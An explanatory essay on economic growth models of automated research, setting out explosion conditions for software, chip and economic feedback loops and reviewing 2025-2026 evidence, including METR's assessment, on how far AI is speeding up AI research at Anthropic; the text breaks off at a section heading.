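# Automated research and development, its feedback loops, and the pace of economic growth

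## What drives economic growth, and where automated research enters

Automated research and development is the use of AI systems for work that scientists and engineers would otherwise do, such as writing and testing software, designing chips or planning experiments. Economists care about it because research is the source of most long-run growth in income, and some of what research improves goes back into research. A better AI model can help build the next one, a cheaper chip lets a laboratory run more AI, and higher output pays for more of both. These are feedback loops, because the output of one round becomes an input to the next. Economists have debated for some time whether such loops would raise the growth of the whole economy a little, a lot or without limit, and they still disagree.

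Economic growth has been steady so far, at least in the richest countries. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) puts the growth of US income per person at 2.0 percent a year since the 1880s. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, but none produced a lasting increase in the growth rate. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could do the same without speeding it up.

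Differences in growth rates compound over time. Over 25 years, an economy grows 1.6-fold at 2 percent a year and 33-fold at 15 percent. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether that rate could rise tenfold, to 30 percent, which would double the economy every two to three years. Davidson calls growth above 30 percent "explosive". The word has a stricter meaning in the mathematics of growth: the growth rate keeps rising, and in the equations output reaches infinity at a finite date.

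### Why more machines are not enough

Most of the work on AI and growth starts from one equation for what an economy can produce:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, which economists measure as total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The exponent α is the weight of capital, commonly set at one third.

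An economy with 100 workers, 100 machines and A = 1 has an output of 100. A second hundred machines raises output to 126, a third hundred to 144 and a fourth to 159, so the successive gains are 26, 18 and 15. Doubling the original output with machines alone takes 800 machines in total. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains that after a while the workers are fully occupied with the machines they already have.

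Machines also wear out. Suppose one unit of output buys one machine, the economy invests a fifth of its output every year, and a tenth of the machines break down every year. The stock of machines then grows until it reaches 283. At that point output is 141, and the fifth that is invested buys 28 new machines a year, just enough to replace those that break. An economy that invested a larger share of its output would also stop growing, though at a higher level.

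The remaining source of long-run growth is technology, A. If technology improves by g percent a year, output per worker grows in the long run by g/(1−α) percent. This is more than g because better technology raises output, and part of the extra output is invested in more machines, which raise output further. With α at one third, technology growth of 1.33 percent a year gives the familiar 2 percent annual growth in output per worker.

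A differs from K in that everyone can use an idea at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls such a good non-rival and gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory where 100 workers make 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles production without a second design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering hours and got a 30-megabyte drive as a result, twice the inputs would have yielded three times the storage. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is why income per person can keep growing.

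Romer contrasts a design, which can be copied and used by many people at once, with a person's ability to add. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, and neither person can work in two places at once. A trained AI model has features of both. Its file can be copied like a design, but each running copy occupies chips that no other copy can use at the same time. AI labour is therefore cheap to reproduce only as long as manufacturers keep making chips.

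### Where ideas come from

The usual equation for new ideas is

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology rises. R is research input, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures the effect of adding researchers at a given moment, and it is below one if, for example, they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows at a constant percentage rate forever if β is zero, but its growth rate falls each year if β is positive.

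Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^β. For that rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow in step, which requires λ times the growth of R to equal β times the growth of A. Rearranged:

long-run growth of technology = r × growth of research input, where r = λ/β

This r, the returns to research, is the number on which much of the later argument turns. With r = 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technology growth of 2 percent. If the workforce stops growing, technology keeps rising but its growth rate sinks towards zero. A one-off doubling of the research budget buys a spurt and a permanently higher level of technology, after which growth returns to its old rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a model with saving and investment: population growth drives the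 long-run rate, while saving and research intensity mostly set levels. (It also finds that the innovation process can become unstable and produce cycles, so even the steady path is not guaranteed.)

The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can keep growing only if the population grows. For a while, a country can grow faster than its long-run rate by educating more people and moving more of them into research, as the United States has done for decades. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* reports a 2014 estimate by Jones and John Fernald that such one-time gains may account for up to 75 percent of US growth over the preceding 50 years. If the population shrinks once these gains end, living standards in these models stagnate.

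All of this depends on β being positive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing growth with the number of effective researchers across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth at the same rate.

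The chip figure is the more encouraging of the two. Over four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. By that rough arithmetic, each doubling of research produced nearly five doublings of density, so r for chips is around 5. In the whole economy, research took 13 years to double, and 13 years of 2 percent growth raises income per person by 29 percent, well short of half a doubling. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a doubling of research produced more than ten times as many doublings of chip density as of income per person.

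Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute this interpretation. Using 45 years of data on US firms' patents, they find that patents per unit of research spending have risen, but that the average firm's growth has declined after controlling for its patents. If patents are a good measure of ideas, which is far from certain, the problem arises somewhere after invention. This affects r, as defined here, less than it might seem to, because r relates research directly to productivity without measuring the ideas in between. It would matter a good deal for AI, though, because whatever is weakening the link between inventions and growth would also limit the gains from a large increase in AI-generated inventions.

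### Slowing, exponential and explosive growth

Let S be the level of some technology, and let it grow according to dS/dt = S^(1−β), where β now combines all the positive and negative effects of S on its own further progress. The growth rate is then S^(−β), which falls as S grows if β is positive, stays constant if β is zero, and rises if β is negative. The table gives the time each successive doubling takes, starting from S = 1, in arbitrary units.

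| Value of β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.34 | Slowing |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.21 | Explosive |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2 units of time, so the solution becomes infinite at time 2. No real economy can become infinite, and critics count this as a flaw in the models. A more modest reading is that growth speeds up until something the equation leaves out, such as land or energy, limits it.

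Exponential growth is familiar but mathematically unusual, because it requires β to be exactly zero. Davidson found that growth theorists have struggled for decades to explain why it would be. Davidson thinks the most likely explanation, at about 75 percent, is that research yields steadily diminishing returns, but the number of researchers has happened to grow exponentially along with the population. If so, the growth rate of 2 percent a year should fall as population growth slows, unless something else supplies the researchers.

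Suppose AI does the research, and an AI twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers. Research input then rises in proportion to the technology itself, so replacing R with S in the idea equation gives dS/dt = S^λ × S^(1−β), or S^(1+λ−β). The exponent is above one when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is larger than one. In that case, diminishing returns still apply, with the same β, but the research workforce grows fast enough to more than offset them. When several fields feed one another, the condition has more terms.

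### The two places where AI enters

AI can take over tasks in making goods or in making ideas, and the consequences differ.

For goods production, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build on a model in which α is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology still improves by 1.33 percent a year, raising α from one third to one half increases growth from 2 percent to 2.7 percent under the formula above. At α = 1, labour drops out and the production function becomes Y = AK. Returns to machines no longer diminish, because output no longer depends on a fixed workforce. Output then grows at g + sA − δ, where s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. If the economy invests 20 percent of output, loses 5 percent of its machines a year, and produces half a unit of output per unit of capital, growth is 5 percent plus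 g. Once technology has doubled, growth is 15 percent plus g. The growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion.

If machines do all research, the idea equation becomes dA/dt = K A^(1−β), and K is no longer fixed: better technology raises output, output buys more research machines, and those machines improve technology. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rates of A and K then rise fast enough for income to become infinite in finite time (Type II), even though people still make all the goods. Their proof requires β to be below one. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy implies a β well above one if λ is one. Under those values, this result would require automating goods production as well as research, or concentrating research on fields such as chips where it is more productive. If tasks cannot easily replace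 one another, the result also requires that no essential task is left to people.

Swapping people for machines makes such a difference, even if the two do the same work, because an economy can buy machines with its output. Davidson calls this kind of input "accumulable", meaning that more output leads to more of it. A rich country can double its factories or data centres by investing in them, but it can't double its adult population this way, and as countries have got richer their people have had fewer children.

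People used to be accumulable in this sense. When food was scarce, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop would explain why growth of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year and only a few hundred to rise from there to 3 percent. As evidence, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were long isolated from each other. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. The ancient output figures are also uncertain enough to fit a single jump around the industrial revolution about as well as a steady acceleration. Around 1880, birth rates in the leading countries began to fall as incomes rose, which broke the loop,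 and growth settled near its present rate. On this account, AI that could stand in for researchers and workers would close the loop again, with more output leading to more chips and robots instead of more people.

### A short history of the idea

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument does not account for diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that even fully automated research slows down if each improvement makes the next one hard enough to find.

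In Romer's 1990 model, more research effort permanently raises the rate of economic growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this, and changed the model so that long-run growth depends on population growth. The idea equation used here comes from his revised model. Jones was writing about human researchers, and his argument did not depend on computers.

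Aghion, Jones and Jones combined the two lines of research in 2017 by adding machines to Jones's equation. In one of their cases, growth explodes with only part of the work automated. Phil Trammell found an error in the proof of this case and supplied a correct derivation in 2023. A more elegant derivation, which Jones credits to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, was added to the chapter in January 2026.

In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson compared this theory with ten thousand years of growth data. He concluded that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. That report treated technology as a single quantity. A second report in 2023 focused on AI development and modelled progress as a product of computing power and software. Based on the second report, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform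 the world* told listeners to expect AI capabilities to improve a thousandfold in a single year within the next 15 years. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in more detail, as a network of sectors that each have their own returns.

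## How progress in one research field speeds up the others

AI systems can do twice as much research if programmers find algorithms that need half the computation, if engineers double the speed of each chip, or if factories make twice as many chips. These kinds of work have different returns, and the people doing each can use the AI that the others have improved. Davidson and colleagues therefore model them separately, as parts of a network, and derive the condition under which the network as a whole keeps accelerating.

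### Two fields that help each other

The simplest network has two fields, software and chips. Let S be the quality of AI software and H the quality of chips, in calculations per chip, with

dS/dt = S^(1−βS) × H^φS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH) × S^φH

As in the earlier idea equation, each β measures how much harder progress becomes as the field advances. Each φ measures a spillover, the help a field gets from the other one. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better AI software can do more of the chip designers' work.

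Suppose both βs are 1, so that neither field could keep up its growth alone. If φS is 0.8, chips that improve by 10 percent a year sustain software growth of 8 percent in the long run. If φH, which measures how much software helps chips, is also 0.8, software growth of 8 percent sustains chip growth of only 6.4 percent, and growth shrinks again with each further round of feedback. If φH is 1.5, the same software growth sustains chip growth of 12 percent, which sustains software growth of 9.6 percent, and both fields keep accelerating.

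One trip round the loop multiplies growth by (φS/βS) × (φH/βH). Growth explodes if this product is above one, which is the same as

βS βH < φS φH

Because only the products matter, a field with very poor returns can still take part in an explosion. If both spillovers were 1, software could have a β of 3, about as bad as the estimates for the economy as a whole, as long as chips had a β below one third. A model with one average technology would not show this possibility.

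### Output that pays for research

A second loop runs through the economy, where higher output pays for laboratory equipment and computers. This loop does not depend on AI and has existed for as long as laboratories have.

Without AI, the loop from higher output to more research equipment to better technology is weak. For this case, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, give capital a weight of 0.4 in making goods and 0.1 in research, and set β at 3.4. A one percent improvement in technology then raises output by 1.67 percent, once the economy has built the extra machines it can afford. If spending on research equipment also rises by 1.67 percent, research input rises by a tenth of that, or 0.167 percent. Dividing by 3.4 gives about 0.05 percent more technology. Each round of the loop therefore adds only about a twentieth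 of the previous improvement, so the total gain is small. The loop is weak because people do most of the work in research, and higher output doesn't increase the number of people.

### Handing tasks to AI

AI labour is different because an economy can buy it. In the model, the amount of AI labour is

Z = S × H × N

where N is the number of chips. Chips and their quality determine how many calculations the economy can do, and software determines how much work it gets out of each calculation. AI does a share f of the tasks in a field and people do the rest, which gives the field a total labour input of L^(1−f) × Z^f. With f at 0.1, twice as much AI labour raises total labour by 7 percent. With f at 1, it doubles total labour.

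There are four such shares: fS for software research, fH for chip research, fA for research on all other technology, and fY for making goods and services. Each field's returns to research, r, are again the long-run growth that one percent more research input sustains. Tracing an increase in AI labour through the four activities gives the explosion condition. Suppose the number of people stays constant while AI labour grows by z percent a year.

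- Research input in software grows by fS × z percent, which sustains software growth of fS rS z.
- In the same way, chip quality grows by fH rH z.
- General technology grows by fA rA z, which adds fA rA z/(1−α) to the growth of output, as in the basic growth model. (Since α is the weight of capital, 1−α is labour's share of income.)
- AI labour also makes goods directly, which adds fY z to the growth of output once the stock of machines has kept pace.

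If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, the number of chips grows as fast as output. AI labour is the product of software, chip quality and chip numbers, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Adding the four contributions gives

z × (fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−α))

This is the growth of AI labour that an initial growth of z can sustain. If it exceeds z, growth feeds on itself and accelerates. The explosion condition is therefore

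fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−α) > 1

The software and chip terms are technological feedback loops, in which better AI improves AI directly. The other two are economic feedback loops, which raise output and so help fund more chips.

When the sum is below one, the loops still amplify growth that comes from elsewhere, such as a growing human workforce. If the sum is 0.5, an outside push that would raise the growth of AI labour by one point raises it by two instead (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If the sum is 0.9, the same push raises it by ten. Growth therefore rises steeply as the sum nears one, and an economy's growth rate could change a lot even if the sum never reaches one.

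### What the estimates imply

Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labour's share of income at 0.6. The chip and general figures go back to Bloom and colleagues' comparisons of progress with research effort. With these numbers the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5 fH + 0.53 fA > 1

| Tasks that AI does | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent in every field | 0.75 | Faster but steady |
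| 15 percent in every field | 1.13 | Explosive |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | On the boundary |
| All software research, 5 percent elsewhere | 1.33 | Explosive |
| 20 percent of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 | On the boundary |
| All general research, nothing else | 0.53 | Faster but steady |

If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every field, the boundary is 13 percent. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that 8 percent is enough to double long-run output growth.

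Chip research has by far the largest weight in the sum. One percent more research input sustains 5 percent better chips, and every AI worker in every field runs on those chips. When 5 percent automation outside software lifts the sum from 1.00 to 1.33, chip research accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 increase. In the condition, automating a task in chip research has five times the effect of automating one in final goods and about ten times the effect of automating one in general research. The column instead gives the ratio of about ten for final goods.

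The last row of the table shows that, in this model, automating all research in science in general, including drugs, materials and energy, provides only about half of what an explosion needs. Most discussions of AI and growth focus on this research. Phil Trammell and Anton Korinek reach a similar result in their review of the growth models. They find that automating all production reliably raises growth a great deal, while automating research alone may not.

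When all fields are automated equally, the results depend most on the estimate for chips, rH. If rH were 2.5 instead of 5, the boundary would move from 13 to 20 percent, and if it were 1, to 28 percent. The figure of 5 comes from the history of Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density, which may be a poor guide to future returns. Changing the software estimate from 0.825 to 1.3, the two values that Davidson and colleagues cite, moves the boundary by less than one percentage point.

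If AI does all software research and little else, the outcome depends on the software figure. Software can sustain an explosion alone at 1.3 but not at 0.825. If AI also automates 5 percent of research in other fields, any software figure above 0.67 is enough. But if the chip figure is only half the assumed value, the lower software estimate gives a sum of 1.03, just above the threshold of 1.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, improvements in chip technology about 65 percent, and growth in chip production about 80 percent. The first figure fits an rS of around 1. The second is much lower than an rH of 5 would suggest, so the historical estimate evidently did not settle the question even for people sympathetic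 to the argument.

### From the condition to a date

The explosion condition does not specify when output would become infinite, a point Davidson and colleagues call a singularity. They point out that just above the boundary, growth accelerates so slowly that reaching a singularity could take many decades.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the timing with a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, the singularity comes within six years. Their column cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. It also cites estimates that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

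When AI does all software research, the growth rate of research input is the sum of the growth rates of software and compute. With rS at 1, software growth exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so any growth in compute makes software progress accelerate. If λ and β are both 1, for example, each doubling of compute doubles the growth rate of software.

The sum in the explosion condition therefore doesn't fully determine the timing. If AI did 20 percent of the tasks in every field, the sum would be 1.51 instead of 1.33, but the same improvement in software would add only a fifth as much research input. Unless the number of chips or researchers grew very fast, software progress would slow down at first and speed up only after chips and output had built up. Fully automating one fast-moving field can therefore bring acceleration sooner than a larger sum that comes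 from slow fields.

"Six years" also needs careful interpretation because output grows so unevenly on the way to a singularity. On the simplest curve that becomes infinite after six years, output doubles in the first three years and reaches ten times its starting level only after 5.4. Something the equations leave out would stop the process before year six, and the result depends heavily on when. A limit that stops growth at a tenfold increase would still leave the economy transformed, while one that stops it at a doubling would mean three years of very fast growth.

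### How far to trust the six years

Estimates of the returns to software research come from chess engines, computer vision and similar programs. A chess engine has one measurable goal, and researchers can test a change cheaply by playing thousands of games. Experiments on large AI models cost much more, and the goals of that research are harder to measure. Data on how much AI currently speeds up AI research would be better evidence than chess, but the available data are hard to interpret.

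Economists estimated all three values of r from periods when research effort grew fairly steadily, but the simulation applies them to research inputs that multiply within a few years. If a thousand times more researchers mostly duplicated each other's work, the historical estimates would be far too high. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns outside steady growth as work still to do, along with estimating the condition for acceleration in a model that includes economic feedback loops.

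The simulation also implies unrealistic investment rates. Fixed shares of output go to chips and other machines, with nobody deciding how much to invest, and building a hundred factories at once costs no more per factory than building one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and note that the model also leaves out construction time.

In the formula for AI labour, software quality multiplies the number of AI workers, so an algorithm that is twice as good has the same effect as twice as many copies of the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the benchmark model of AI research implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure behind the first GPT models. The alternative is to separate efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute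 on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

Running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher would achieve less than the formula suggests. But the explosion condition treats the share of tasks that are automated as fixed, and in practice better AI would take over more tasks. A model that includes this effect has an additional feedback loop, and growth in it might explode from a starting point that fails the simpler condition.

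The biggest assumption in the expression L^(1−f) × Z^f is that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour. With AI doing 10 percent of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour doubles the total, and another thousandfold doubles it again, while the same people do the other 90 percent. In many kinds of work that is impossible. A laboratory with unlimited data analysis still has to wait for its one microscope. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important and that the 13 percent figure ignores them, but they also show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

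Davidson and colleagues also consider why the mechanisation of farming caused no growth explosion, even though tractors should have strengthened the old feedback loop in which more food supported more people, who produced more ideas. They suggest that perhaps the world was on course for an explosion, that returns diminish less in software and chips than elsewhere, or that some limit outside the model intervened. The second explanation strengthens the case for an explosion driven by AI. But a limit outside the model would apply to AI as well, and their condition for explosive growth cannot rule one out.

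### A model in which investment responds

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lets investment vary in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025). An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner also divides the available compute between training new AI models and running existing ones. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and running more AI adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can do. These workers raise output, which pays for further investment.

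In GATE, investment thus determines the automation share, whereas Davidson and colleagues choose it in advance. *GATE* (2025) also includes several constraints that their simulation lacks. The cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Software and chip efficiency have upper limits, and progress slows as each gets closer to its limit. If software could improve 10,000-fold in total, its progress would have slowed to half the normal speed by the time it had improved 100-fold. Tasks are also hard to substitute for each other, with a default elasticity of about 0.6.

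GATE leaves out a loop that Davidson and colleagues include. It holds general productivity constant, so AI never speeds up research on medicine, materials or anything else outside chips and software. This is partly because the model would often produce infinite consumption if AI could raise general productivity, and a planner can't choose the best of several paths with infinite consumption in the usual way.

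Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

A calculation with GATE's equation for combining tasks shows why they do not. If AI does 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone moves to the other 70 percent, total labour input rises at most about 2.5-fold. The limit is nearly sixfold if AI does half of all tasks, and about 21-fold if it does 70 percent. Because automation keeps raising the limit, an economy that moves through these stages within a few years grows very fast throughout, while one that stopped at 30 percent would slow down after reaching the first limit. The result therefore depends mostly on how quickly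 AI takes over new tasks.

Potlogea and Ho combined three assumptions meant to slow growth in the model. Developers captured only part of the benefits of their research, investors thought AI was equally likely to stall at 30 percent of tasks or to automate all of them, and workers whose tasks AI took over never found other work. The modeled economy still grew 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and growth passed 30 percent a year around full automation.

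The model does much worse on investment. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The planner spends so much because AI that could do all human work would take over tasks for which employers now pay about $50 trillion a year, so reaching it sooner is very valuable. The default run also gives world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

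Potlogea and Ho are unsure why GATE's planner invests so much more in AI than the world does. Weaker incentives for research hardly change the planner's spending in 2025. Adding uncertainty lowers AI investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output, still far above anything seen so far. They conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but concede that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely for a gap this large, since the first would require investors to be overlooking one of the biggest opportunities in history. Epoch AI itself advises using the model for broad patterns, and warns that for some settings the results may be errors of the optimisation procedure.

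Investors may be accounting for one of the simplifications that Epoch AI lists. In GATE, a digital worker can replace a person in any task as soon as the AI is good enough, including tasks that involve lifting, wiring or driving. Epoch AI notes that many of these tasks would also require equipment such as robots, which someone would have to design, build and pay for.

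## How far AI already speeds up AI research, and what limits that loop

In the software loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find even better ones. The chips can stay the same, so this loop can run faster than one that requires new factories. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, is a small example. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that it found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent.

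Progress in algorithms is usually measured by how much training it takes to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. People did most of the work behind that fall, so the figure doesn't show how much AI adds.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Suppose that 1 percent more efficient algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.8 percent. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. One weak step therefore weakens the whole loop. If researchers had no use for more capable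 AI, the loop's strength would be zero no matter how fast AI improved.

Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, as in the idea equation. Suppose this effect has a strength of 0.4 as well, for a total of 0.8. When algorithms are 1 percent better, discovery is then only 0.8 percent faster, which is too little to keep up the percentage rate of growth. If AI helped researchers twice as much, the total would be 1.2, and algorithms would improve at an ever faster rate without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. (The multi-sector explosion condition works the same way, with more loops in the sum.)

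### Fifteen percent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Across models, each doubling of training compute has been associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, gaining one point requires algorithms roughly 15 percent more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have all grown about threefold a year, which implies that the returns to research, r, are about 1. Improving algorithms by 15 percent therefore takes about 15 percent more research, and the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least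 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

The figure of 9 percent comes from a rough comparison of two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, and studies at the time found no clear benefit to engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

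Nine percent is probably too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Even if that figure were right, it describes only people's work, and research also takes compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in research, as in one of Greenblatt's models, four times the labour gives only 2.1 times the research, or about 5 percent per point.

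The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With the higher estimate and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining up to spring 2026.

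The more robust finding is that the return is rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked technical workers how much AI raised the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR doubts the size of these estimates, and the forecast implies a smaller percentage gain from March 2026 to March 2027 than in the year before.

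Code output has grown by more than any of these estimates. Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If coding previously took half of a researcher's time, and the new code is as good as the old, the simplest formula gives a productivity gain of a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. In a July note, METR (2026) found that every standard formula it tried gave a factor of more than 2.

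### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the current speed of the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

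METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

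METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, so outsiders can't assess the 80 percent estimate. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

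Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

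Researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure in three steps.

- Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.
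- Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute count equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so two- to threefold faster progress takes four to nine times the labour.
- After some months at the higher speed, the easiest discoveries are gone, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. This is close to Cotra's result, but it relies on the same kind of self-report as the doubtful fourfold figure.

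All this assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old pace. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it probably didn't, because a laboratory whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. In Greenblatt's model, labour has a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both are four times what they would otherwise have been, progress is four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

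If Tadepalli is right, a feedback loop without additional chips is considerably weaker than METR's figure suggests. The additional chips may still be part of an economic feedback loop, in which a company sells better AI and spends the revenue on research. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within individual companies, long before AI visibly affects the whole economy.

### Whether researchers can do without more experiments

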